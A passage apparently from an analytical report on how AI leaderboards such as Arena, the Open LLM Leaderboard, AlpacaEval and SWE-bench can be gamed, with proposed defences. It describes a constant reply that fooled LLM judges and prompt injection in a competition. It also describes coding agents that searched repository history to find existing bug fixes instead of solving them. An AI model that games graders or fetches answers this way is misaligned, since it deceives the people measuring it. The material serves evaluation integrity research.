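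Arena then fits one set of strengths to both kinds of result by minimising, apart from a small technical penalty,

(1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factuality

where w is the weight on factuality, 25% by default. Setting w to zero gives a ranking by votes alone.

Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and found 87% of them true. Models that voters liked tended to be slightly more factual, but the relationship was weak. Most top models lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply, while OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady.

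The weak relationship doesn't mean that voters prefer falsehoods. As Arena points out, a model can be perfectly factual by refusing to say anything useful, and voters rightly mark it down. Because the measure averages the truth of the claims, an answer with ten claims, each 87% likely to be true, gets the same score as an answer with five such claims, although the longer answer would contain twice as many false statements on average. A developer could also raise a model's factuality score by having it add obvious truths.

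The votes do track correctness to some extent. In the maths sample, Jung and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between being right and winning, where 1 is perfect agreement. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model ranked 19th overall, came first in maths by votes and fourth by accuracy.

The overall ranking is a poorer guide to performance on particular tasks. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The rank correlation between that category and the overall ranking was only 0.60, compared with more than 0.93 for applied engineering. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain the votes, and its explanations for Claude's wins in data processing were correctness and precision. Few Arena prompts need such care, so doing well on them has little effect on a model's overall rank.

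Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released Maverick 15th of the 101 models that the research group tracked at the time, on an index that combines many fixed tests. LMArena tracked a different set of models, so 15th place on Epoch AI's list and 32nd on LMArena's may not be far apart, but neither rank supports the second place in Meta's launch post.

### Checking that the tested model is the released one

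A developer that lists a model shortly before its official release must now confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. It must also give Arena public access to the model for at least 30 days. These conditions would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard unless Meta had released that same version within two weeks.

The written confirmation applies only to this early-listing route, not to models that a developer tests under a codename and then releases in the usual way.

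Meta's own documentation revealed the Maverick substitution, but a more careful company could leave out such a detail. Arena would then have to compare the models itself. It could send prompts from the anonymous battles to the public version and train a classifier to distinguish its answers from those given in the battles, much as Sun and colleagues did to tell chat models apart. If the classifier could identify the source of new answers clearly better than chance, something must have changed. That might be the model, but it might also be hidden instructions, randomness settings or a software fault, so Arena would still have to ask the developer for an explanation.

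A cruder check is to compare the model's scores from votes cast before and after its release. With 3,000 votes from before and 2,000 from after, the difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so a fall of up to 20 points could be chance. Picking the best of many private variants would also cause a fall, even if the model stayed the same. Arena would probably notice a change as large as Maverick's this way, but not a subtle one.

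Outsiders can run the same comparisons only if Arena publishes answers from before the release, as LMArena did for Maverick. They can do this best when the developer has released the model's weights, because they can then run the public version themselves. A company that serves its model only from its own servers can change it at any time, including after Arena has finished checking.

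## What the operator controls: sampling, removal, data sharing and paid testing

Arena's own decisions can skew the ranking even if every voter is honest. Arena decides how often each model appears in battles, how long it stays in the pool, and how much of the resulting data the model's developer receives. Since September 2025, Arena has also sold evaluations to companies whose models it ranks.

### Who gets the battles

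Under the policy that LMArena published in May 2025, each model had a sampling weight that set its relative chance of being picked for a battle. A new model had a weight of 5 until it collected 3,000 votes, the ten highest-scoring models had 3, and most others had 1. In a pool of 40 models with one newcomer, the newcomer would appear in about 15% of battles, each top-ten model in 9% and each of the rest in 3%.

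*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports more uneven rates for January to March 2025. The largest share of battles that a single model appeared in on any day was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

These figures are daily peaks. With only about 150 sampled battles a day, chance could shift a 34% reading by seven or eight points, and picking the busiest day favours readings that chance pushed up. But 34% is more than twice the newcomer's share in the example, so a launch boost of the size LMArena later published probably doesn't explain all of it.

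Singh and colleagues also estimated each developer's share of all Arena data from the number of battles that included its models. Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The gap is smaller per model. In the table, the number of proprietary models is the study's total of 243 models minus the two open groups.

| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
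|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one. Company totals matter more for training, because a company can pool the data that all its models receive. The precision of the scores depends more on the number of votes per model.

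LMArena objected that the study put open-source models at 8.8%, while LMArena's own statistics put open models at 40.9%. The study's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

Appearing in more battles doesn't raise a model's score by itself, because the model also gets more chances to lose. But models that Arena rarely shows have less certain scores and are easier targets for false votes.

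LMArena said the rates were uneven because it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. This is a reasonable aim for a site that depends on unpaid visitors, who might leave if they mostly saw weak answers. Showing the best models more often also directs votes to the top of the table, where the gaps are small and readers pay most attention.

Singh and colleagues would prefer a rule that Arena's founders had proposed themselves, which picks the pairs of models whose results are least certain. If two models have met n times and s measures how much their results vary, the chance of drawing that pair again is proportional to

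s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

When s is equal, a pair of models compared 100 times is about 30 times as likely to be sampled as a pair compared 1,000 times. The researchers found no sign that Arena used this rule in practice.

Arena's April 2026 policy replaced the fixed weights. A public model's chance of appearing is now "typically uniform", with adjustments. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model. An outsider could use the old weights to calculate how often a model should appear and compare this with the record, but the new wording is too loose for that calculation.

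### What a developer can learn from the battles

A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Each battle sends a prompt to two models, so OpenAI's 20.4% share of appearances could have given it the prompts from up to 41% of battles, or fewer if two of its own models were sometimes paired. Testing private variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

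Developers whose models run on another company's servers got less data. According to Singh and colleagues, they often had to rely on public data or ask for up to 20% of the data involving their models. LMArena's May 2025 policy also offered developers of unreleased models up to 20% of the votes, which show which answer won, unlike prompts alone.

Old prompts partly predict new ones. Among the prompts Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Developers can also learn from old prompts what Arena's visitors tend to ask about and in which languages.

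To estimate how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. The rest of the mix came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, translations, maths and code, and all three versions trained for the same number of steps. The researchers tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

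| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The often-quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The rise was 26.4 percentage points, which took the model from losing about three in four comparisons with Llama to winning about half. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 204 points. The relative figure is large partly because the starting win rate was low. The same 204 points would raise a win rate of 50% to 76%, a relative gain of 53%.

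Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, barely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU is a weak check because it doesn't involve writing answers, so a model that had become better at conversation in general might show the same pattern.

LMArena replied that the result doesn't support any claim about the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a static test judged by a language model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation describes models that differ in many ways, and it might no longer hold once a developer trains on data resembling the test.

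LMArena was therefore right that nobody can infer a 112% gain, or 204 points, on its leaderboard from the experiment. The experiment still makes some advantage there plausible, since the training data and the test prompts both came from Arena's visitors. Entering the three versions on Arena would have measured that advantage directly.

### Why removing one model changes the others

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles, because developers shut some down and votes on outdated models leave fewer for new ones. Retiring a model normally ends its battles but leaves its old votes in the calculation, where they still affect other models' scores.

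Retiring models becomes a problem when visitors' requests change. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and only 20% of the time on another. If the two models meet equally often on both, B wins 55% overall, a lead of 35 rating points. But if the operator retires D before the second kind of task becomes common, B's win rate against D stays near 90%, a lead of about 380 points. Retiring D halfway through the four-model simulation changed the order of the whole ranking.

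The simulation uses an extreme reversal and invented win rates, so it shows how the error arises but not how large it is on Arena. Arena's mix of prompts has changed, however, with Russian rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have received little credit for that skill.

Retiring models also thins the comparison graph, which links every pair of models that have met in a battle. Bradley–Terry can compare two models that never met if both faced some of the same opponents, but the estimate is less precise when fewer battles link them. If 100 battles between evenly matched models connect an older group to a newer one, the gap between the groups has a standard error of about 35 points, however many battles take place inside each group. With no connecting battles, the gap is undefined, because adding 100 points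 to every model in one group would leave the predictions for all recorded battles unchanged.

Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. The fitted ranking was correct when every model could meet every other, but four of the seven were in the wrong place when each could meet only some of the others. On Arena, new models meet established ones from the start, so a complete break between groups of models seems unlikely. It is more plausible that only a few battles connect the oldest models to the newest.

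Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured how removing a model affects rankings based on real votes. In each dataset, they used influence functions to find the model whose removal would change the order most, then deleted all of its battles and refitted the ranking.

| Dataset | Share of votes deleted | Models that moved | Largest move (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 6.2% | 28 | 10 |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 6.2% | 25 | 5 |
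| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 |
| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | 0 |

On Chatbot Arena, deleting one of 64 models changed the rank of 28 others. The paper also reports five changes in top-ten membership. However, it reports two such changes in a tennis dataset with only ten players, where removing one can't push another out of the top ten, so the five are more likely to be top-ten models that changed places.

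The disruption was widespread but mostly small. The reported change in rank correlation implies that about 29 of the 1,953 remaining pairs of models switched order, presumably those with nearly equal scores. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was to the others.

This was a worst case, because the researchers chose the most disruptive model and also deleted its past votes. Arena normally keeps those votes when it retires a model. The result is closer to what would happen if Arena deleted a model from its records, for example after finding that the developer had submitted the wrong version.

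The number of models Arena had retired was also disputed. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models as "silently deprecated", meaning Arena had cut their sampling rates to almost zero without notice, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The two numbers add up to more than 243, so at least nine models must be in both groups, and Arena had not retired those silently. By the study's count, 80% of proprietary models were out of use, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The gap is modest, and open models may have been older or weaker on average.

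LMArena accepted part of this criticism and promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. Its May 2025 rule allowed it to retire a model with 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three companies offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues pointed out that nobody could audit the rule because it defined neither a series nor whose prices counted. In its current policy, Arena gives similar reasons as examples and reserves the right to retire models.

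### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

When the project became a company in April 2025, the founders promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that they were already considering charging developers for evaluations. The company raised a $100 million seed round in May.

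On 16 September 2025, the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI developers and other businesses. Customers get detailed analyses of how Arena's users respond to a model, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times. According to the research firm Sacra, developers use the service to test unreleased versions of their models on the same platform that produces the public rankings.

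The business grew quickly:

- In January 2026, the company announced a $150 million funding round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that its valuation had tripled in seven months. Annualised revenue, meaning recent income scaled up to a full year, was $30 million.
- By June 2026, annualised revenue had reached $100 million, or about $8 million a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.
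- On 8 October 2026, Arena announced another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round, as IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported.

Arena therefore earns money from companies with a strong interest in its rankings. Constantin reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on use and is not recurring. A customer unhappy with its rank could presumably cut its spending without waiting for a subscription to end.

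Charging by use also gives Arena a reason to welcome more testing. Singh and colleagues suggested limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Such a limit could reduce Arena's revenue if it also applied to paid tests. Revenue isn't necessarily why Arena has no such limit, because it already allowed as many variants as capacity permitted before it sold evaluations.

TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Arena's backers. The January announcement and reports of the October round don't name any of the three as investors. They may have supported Arena in another way, such as by paying for evaluations.

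### What protects neutrality, and what outsiders can check

The founders cite what they call structural neutrality, meaning that the public's votes decide the scores and every model goes through the same process. When it launched AI Evaluations, the company committed to evaluating all models by the same method, reserving "a sizable portion" of sampling for public and open-source models, keeping key datasets public, and offering flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models. It also promised to rank public models by the same method regardless of commercial interest.

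Arena also has a financial reason to keep these promises. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) describes Arena's pitch as giving businesses that spend millions on AI a reliable, independent way to compare models. If customers caught Arena selling ranks, the service would lose much of its value. That risk strongly deters crude favouritism, but it does much less to deter small decisions that outsiders would struggle to detect, and none of the four commitments provides for an outside auditor.

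Outsiders can check some of Arena's work. With the full voting record that LMArena promised to publish, anyone can recalculate the scores and count how often each public model appeared. But the record covers only the votes that Arena used, so it can't show whether the filters threw out more votes for one company than for another. It also doesn't show which companies pay or how much.

Arena also announces changes to its scoring, and these changes can favour some models for good reasons. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed how its agent ranking measures steerability, a model's response to users' corrections. The old score rewarded models for fixing mistakes after a correction, so a model that made few mistakes earned little credit. Arena said this had undervalued the newest leading models. The explanation is public and makes sense, but outsiders cannot know which other changes Arena considered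 and rejected.

More of Arena's rankings now depend on definitions like this. Arena introduced an alignment ranking with its October funding round that measures, among other things, how often models take actions nobody requested or falsely report that a task is finished. Arena has to decide what counts as each kind of failure and how much it matters. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary table, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

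No published evidence shows that Arena has ranked paying customers higher. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes unequal sampling and private testing from before Arena had a paid service, so these can't have been favours to paying customers. But they show that large companies can end up with advantages without paying for them.

Even a list of the operator's customers wouldn't show whether it favors them, because the companies with the best models probably also spend the most on evaluation, so customers would tend to rank higher even under a fair system. A better test would compare each company's scores before and after it became a customer, using other companies' models and independent tests as a baseline.

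A customer's rise in the ranking after paying Arena could also have an innocent cause. Arena sells its service as a way to find a model's weaknesses and improve it, using feedback from the same people who vote on the leaderboard. A customer that follows this feedback should rise even if Arena treats its votes like everyone else's.

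## Gaming community benchmarks that do not use votes

Community benchmarks that rank models by fixed tests or automated judges have no votes to falsify, but developers who want a high rank can still train a model on the test questions or tune its answers to the judge. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 leaderboards. Fifteen used fixed tests, and eight of those both published their questions and accepted models from outsiders. The paper also describes a more dangerous motive for seeking a high rank, which is to attract downloads of a model with hidden harmful behaviour.

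### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known leaderboard of this kind was the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from 2023 to 2025. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company's researchers had found it nearly impossible to reproduce other developers' published scores. Many developers had chosen prompts or settings that favored their own models. Hugging Face therefore gave every model the same questions in the same order.

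Anyone could submit a model with public weights to the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Hugging Face tested it for free on spare computing time. The first version of the leaderboard covered about 7,400 models. The second, launched in June 2024, had results for 4,576 when it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Clémentine Fourrier, the lead maintainer, said in Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* that startups sometimes thanked her team because a high rank had helped them raise money.

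Kearns notes that Hugging Face made results public and permanent to discourage selective reporting. On Arena, by contrast, a developer can test private variants and never publish their scores. But developers on the Hugging Face leaderboard could still ask for an entry's removal before submitting an updated version, according to its FAQ, and models that their makers deleted from Hugging Face also dropped out of the ranking. More importantly, the questions and scoring software were public, so a developer could test 50 variants privately and submit only the best.

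### Models that had seen the test

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions, by accident or on purpose. The model may then repeat memorised answers, and its score no longer shows how well it would do on similar questions. A maintainer explained in *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)* that reworded test questions also count as contamination. Training on unrelated material that happens to raise a score does not count.

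Users uncovered one of the largest cases of contamination. *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* reported that two popular training sets contained questions from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's tests. It listed ten models in the top 20 that seemed to descend from this data, though two turned out to come from a cleaned copy of one dataset. The maintainers ran their own check, confirmed the contamination, and started hiding flagged models by default.

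The problem spread through merging, which combines the weights of existing models and needs little or no new training. Hobbyists merged the highest-scoring models, submitted the results, and then merged the best of those. rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* traces this process for the model Marcoroni-7B-v3. Users suspected it because its TruthfulQA score was five points higher than that of the model it was built on. It later disappeared from Hugging Face without being flagged, so the suspicion was never settled, but by then the leaderboard included many models derived from it. The user mlabonne, who had made several popular merges, said the maintainers should flag all of these models, including mlabonne's own.

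Even an openly contaminated model could spread through merging. The maker of Garrulus wrote in *so whats the hypothesis?* that they had deliberately trained the leading model on slightly altered questions from one test, as research. The maintainers flagged Garrulus, but other people merged it and its successor, Turdus, into new models. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, then reported that every seven-billion-parameter model scoring above the merge NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Other users traced NeuralBeagle14-7B back to Marcoroni.

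A contaminated model can still be good. One user estimated that a flagged model with an average score of 75 should have scored about 66, which was still very good for its size. Another preferred the same model to larger ones for fantasy games. The inflated scores mainly hurt readers who used the ranking to compare models, and developers whose uncontaminated models ranked below dozens of merges.

### Finding contaminated models

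The maintainers reviewed each reported model by hand. In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, they told CoreyMorris that they had rejected automatic flagging because people could use it against a competitor's model. False flags would have been equivalent to false votes on a voting-based leaderboard. But manual review was slow, and people derived new models from contaminated ones that were still awaiting review.

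Software was of limited help in detecting models that had memorised benchmark questions. Such a model tends to predict a question's exact wording unusually well, so the maintainers' tool compared a model's predictions with those of a related model assumed not to have memorised the questions. This required knowing what the submitted model was derived from, and many submitters didn't disclose that. Checking every old entry would also have taken a lot of computing, because the leaderboard hadn't saved the probabilities the tool needed. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024), the maintainer Alina Lozovskaia said that no detection algorithm was well established yet and that users were quick to report suspicious scores.

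The site also hid merged models by default. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that this made legitimate merges look suspect. The default also gave developers a reason not to label their merges, and in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported unlabelled merges in the top 50.

### New tests, then closure

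Hugging Face replaced all the tests in June 2024, saying that models had reached human level on several of them, that some models had trained on the questions of two others, and that some tests contained errors. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, the change moved some models up to 59 places. Latent Space considered overfitting or contamination the most likely explanation for the large moves. That probably explains some of them, but the new tests also measured different skills, and Hugging Face changed how it averaged the scores.

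The leaderboard closed in 2025 because it had become obsolete. Kearns reports that the maintainers thought the six new tests missed the reasoning and agentic abilities that were improving fastest. A day later, burtenshaw argued on Hugging Face that many community-run leaderboards would be more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. A user replied that independent developers had lost the one place where they could compare their models with everyone else's.

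In February 2026, Hugging Face introduced a decentralised replacement. Its *Community Evals* (2026) explains that each test can now host its own leaderboard, anyone can propose a result, and a badge marks results that can be reproduced. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the site keeps a public history of submissions. These features help against invented scores and undisclosed settings, but not against contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time.

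Contamination may still affect comparisons between open and closed models. Ihle (2026) estimated from 17 selected benchmarks that open models were four to six months behind closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Training on public questions could explain the difference, but so could a tendency for private tests to cover skills on which open models are weaker.

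### Learning a hidden test from its scores

Each score an operator returns reveals something about the answers, even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 400 sets of random answers. Each set gets about 50%. A set that gets 52% agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and so does a set that gets 48% once every answer is reversed. If the submitter reverses the sets that scored below half and then takes the majority answer to each question, the result will score about 69% on the test but would still score 50% on new questions.

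This is much more effective than best-of-N selection because it combines information from all the scores. Publishing the best of the 400 random sets would give about 55%.

Developers can overfit in a similar way without meaning to, by keeping only the changes that raise the score. Those on the Open LLM Leaderboard did this collectively when they merged models. Hugging Face found highly ranked models that had gone through more than 20 rounds of merging or further training. Even with clean training data, selecting the top scorers in each round would favour models that happened to suit the benchmark's questions.

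### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. In terms of accuracy, their mechanism works as follows:

1. Choose a step η, such as five percentage points, and start with a best score B of zero.
2. For each submission, calculate its accuracy A on the hidden test.
3. If A is greater than B + η, set B to A, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
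4. Report B, whether or not it has changed.

In the example above, the first random submission would probably get a reported score of 50%. A later submission would need more than 55% to change the reported score, and fewer than one random submission in a thousand would achieve that. The submitter would most likely see the same score 400 times and have no better-scoring submissions to combine.

Blum and Hardt proved that, for a suitable η, the reported score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With high probability,

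|B − A*| ≤ C × (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

where A* is the highest true accuracy among the submissions, n is the number of test questions, k is the number of submissions and C is a constant. The proof relies on B changing rarely. With a step of five points it can rise at most 20 times, so there are relatively few possible sequences of reports, and each reveals little about the test. The number of submissions therefore enters the bound only through a logarithm. If the operator reports every score, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

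This is a worst-case guarantee, and it is loose for small tests. With 400 submissions, the expression multiplied by C is 23 percentage points for a test of 1,000 questions and under six points for a test of 100,000. The mechanism also hides real improvements smaller than η, which matters when the leading models have similar scores. If the operator keeps a separate best score for each account, a person with many accounts can learn more than the bound implies.

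The Ladder can't stop anyone from training on leaked answers. The proof assumes that submitters know nothing about the test questions except what they learn from the reported scores. If a developer has the answer key, its first submission might score 95%, and the Ladder would report that score. Fourrier told Latent Space that institutions had asked for the hidden answers to GAIA, a test of AI assistants that she helped create, and that her team refused.

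### Automated judges in place of voters

Grading against fixed answers doesn't work well for tasks such as writing a cover letter, so some benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's response to each of 805 instructions with a reference model's response. The leaderboard ranks models by how often the judge prefers their responses, adjusted for length.

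Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested LLM judges with a program that gave the same reply to every instruction. The reply answered none of the instructions, but its structure misled the judge about what it was supposed to compare. The program won 86.5% of the time on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, and scored 83.0% on ArenaHard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers prepared the reply without using the benchmarks' instructions, so keeping those secret would not have prevented the attack. Rewording the judge's prompt and filtering out improbable text didn't reliably prevent it either.

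An operator could catch a model that gives the same reply to every prompt by reading a few outputs. A more careful cheater could put misleading text inside ordinary answers, which would be harder to notice.

A similar case arose in a real competition organised with Meta, where tereka asked in *Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?* why an entry had a perfect score. The organisers attributed the score to prompt injection (text that a language model mistakes for instructions), not leaked data. They were discussing clearer rules and technical fixes with Meta, and reserved the right to disqualify such entries.

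Later judges addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Panorama of LM evaluations*, Fourrier (2025) recommends randomly swapping the order of the answers, adjusting for length, and using a jury of several models so that none can favour its own style. These measures mainly reduce ordinary biases, although with a jury a cheater must also fool several judges at once. Messing found that averaging over judges and instructions also reduces measurement error. In 2025, ArenaHard's second version introduced new prompts and used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. A reply designed for an older judge may fail under the new version, but a cheater can design another reply for the new judges.

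Training a judge to recognise empty replies is a more direct fix. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models that check answers against a known solution often accepted replies containing no solution. The researchers trained a new judge on thousands of examples of such replies marked as wrong, and it almost stopped making this mistake. It is less certain how well the new judge resists tricks unlike those examples.

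### Coding agents that found the answer

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a real bug from an open-source project and runs the project's tests, rather than relying on a judge, to see whether the agent has fixed it. In September 2025, Jacob Kahn of Meta reported in *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation* that the test environments still contained later versions of some projects, including the fixes. Agents running on Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder had searched the project history and found information about the solution.

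The maintainers removed the later history from the environments. They said the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs by a tiny fraction of agents and did not change the overall picture. The fix works only for developers who use the updated environments. In January 2026, IQuest Lab lowered its coding model's published score from 81.4% to 76.2% after outsiders noticed that its agent could access the later history.

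Neither case requires a developer who intended to cheat, because an agent trying to fix a bug may find the existing fix by itself. The fixes can also end up in training data because the projects are public, and cleaning the environment does not prevent this. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version of the benchmark, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

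### What voting avoids and what it adds

Voting largely avoids contamination because visitors keep writing new prompts and there is no answer key to leak. It also works for closed models. The Open LLM Leaderboard excluded closed models because their makers could change them without notice. An operator that tests a closed model on hidden questions also has to send those questions to the company's servers.

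Fixed tests are easier to check afterwards than votes, since rerunning a battle can't show whether the original voter was sincere. Anyone with a model's weights can rerun a fixed test years later, using the same questions and settings. The settings matter a lot. Fourrier told Latent Space that changing only the layout of the questions moved MMLU scores by up to 30 points out of 100.

Cheating on a fixed test also does less damage to other models than false votes do, because false votes shift those models' scores too. When Hugging Face hid a contaminated model, the models below it moved up, but their scores stayed the same.

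Fewer people can manipulate a fixed test than a voting site. An outsider can't lower a rival's score on a fixed test by submitting a bad model, and a bettor who wants Google to finish first can't raise the score of a model that only Google can train. On a voting site, anyone with a browser can try to do either by casting votes.

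## What a manipulation-resistant crowdsourced evaluation would require

An operator that wants to rank models by public votes has to make each kind of manipulation take more effort or money than the result is worth. Most of the rules that would help are already used on some site or proposed in a recent paper. Nearly all of them have drawbacks for honest voters, developers or the operator.

### Prompts that voters do not choose

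An attacker who writes the prompts can choose ones that make the target model easy to recognise. TTS Arena prevents this by counting only votes on unused prompts from its own pool. Visitors can still enter their own text to compare voices, but those votes don't count.

This rule blocks direct questions about identity and hampers detectors built for a single prompt, but attackers could still recognise a model in other ways. The operator should also limit how many prompts an account can skip, because otherwise an attacker could keep skipping until a convenient one came up.

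The prompt pool has to be large, because each prompt counts only once. If a site reused a small pool, developers could collect its prompts from their logs and train on them, as they can with a public test.

The main drawback is a loss of realism. Speech evaluations lose little, because a listener can judge whether a voice sounds human whatever the sentence. Chat evaluations lose more, because a person who wants help with their own cover letter knows which draft suits them, while a stranger judging the same two drafts has to guess.

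Letting visitors write the prompts doesn't produce a representative sample either. Jung and colleagues examined about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025 and found that roughly 30% of the prompts were about software development. Over 1,000 prompts were only greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. Another 205 asked how many r's are in "strawberry". These two groups make up less than 1% of the data, so the large share of programming prompts probably matters more.

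An operator could build its pool from prompts that earlier visitors agreed to share, and publish a separate ranking based on visitors' own prompts. If a model did much better in the second ranking, the operator should look at who had been voting for it. But choosing the pool gives the operator another way to influence the result, so it should publish the pool's mix of subjects and languages.

### Limiting the influence of one account

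Login and rate limits restrict how much an account can vote, but an operator can also limit each account's influence when it calculates the scores. A weighted Bradley–Terry fit chooses the strengths that minimise

Σ w × [−h log p − (1 − h) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all votes. As before, p is the predicted chance that model A wins and h records whether it did. The new term, w, is the weight of the vote. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use such weights to study what happens when votes disappear, but an operator could use them to discount votes, for example by setting

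w = q × min(1, c/Q)

Here q is the operator's estimate of the probability that the vote is genuine, Q is the sum of these estimates over all votes from the same account, and c is the maximum total weight of one account's votes. With c = 20, if an account casts 100 fully trusted votes, each gets a weight of 0.2. If all 100 were false wins for a model with 10,000 honest votes, they would raise its score by 0.7 points instead of 3.5.

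Discounting votes makes the scores less precise. A model's standard error becomes 347 × √(Σw²)/Σw, where the sums are over the weights w of the model's votes. If half of a model's 10,000 votes had a weight of 0.2, its standard error would rise from 3.5 to 4.2 points.

TTS Arena leaves out suspicious votes. It also adjusts every score slightly towards the average, so that a model with a few wins and no losses doesn't get an unreasonably high rating. The effect of this adjustment disappears after a few hundred votes.

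A trimmed fit would exclude the accounts whose votes agree least with the ranking:

minimise Σ L(a) over the strengths and over K, the set of accounts kept

L(a) is the average error on account a's votes, and K must contain, say, 95% of accounts. The software fits the ranking, drops the 5% of accounts with the largest average error, refits, and repeats until K stops changing.

Trimming would catch people who often vote for weak models over much stronger ones, but it is nearly useless for close contests, because when two models are level, p is 0.5 and every vote has the same error, whether it is honest or false. Trimming would also remove honest voters with unusual needs, like the Gulf Arabic speakers on the Arabic speech site. A cap on each account seems better because it doesn't require guessing who is honest.

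The operator can also calculate how few votes would overturn each lead. If a result is fragile, Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest reporting it cautiously, collecting more data or delaying the update, rather than treating the influential votes as invalid.

### Ranking by lower bounds or in tiers

TTS Arena sorts models by the lower end of their score's confidence interval, lists them after 100 votes and labels them "Preliminary" until they have 300. By the simple formula, a model with 100 votes has an interval of ±68 points, so it would be ranked as if its score were 68 points lower. This penalty also reduces the advantage of publishing the best of many barely tested variants.

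Ranking models by the lower bound of their confidence interval is less effective against false votes, because these votes narrow the interval as well as raising the score. Suppose a new model has won half of its 100 battles. Adding 50 false wins raises its score by 120 points and its lower bound by 129. Even 300 extra votes split equally between wins and losses would raise the lower bound by 34 points without changing the score.

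If models are ranked by the lower bound of their scores, the operator could also raise a model's rank by showing it more often. The lower bound is about 11 points below the score for a model with 4,000 votes, and about five points below for one with 16,000. Lower-bound ranking therefore needs a fixed rule for how often each model is shown, or a comparison at equal numbers of votes.

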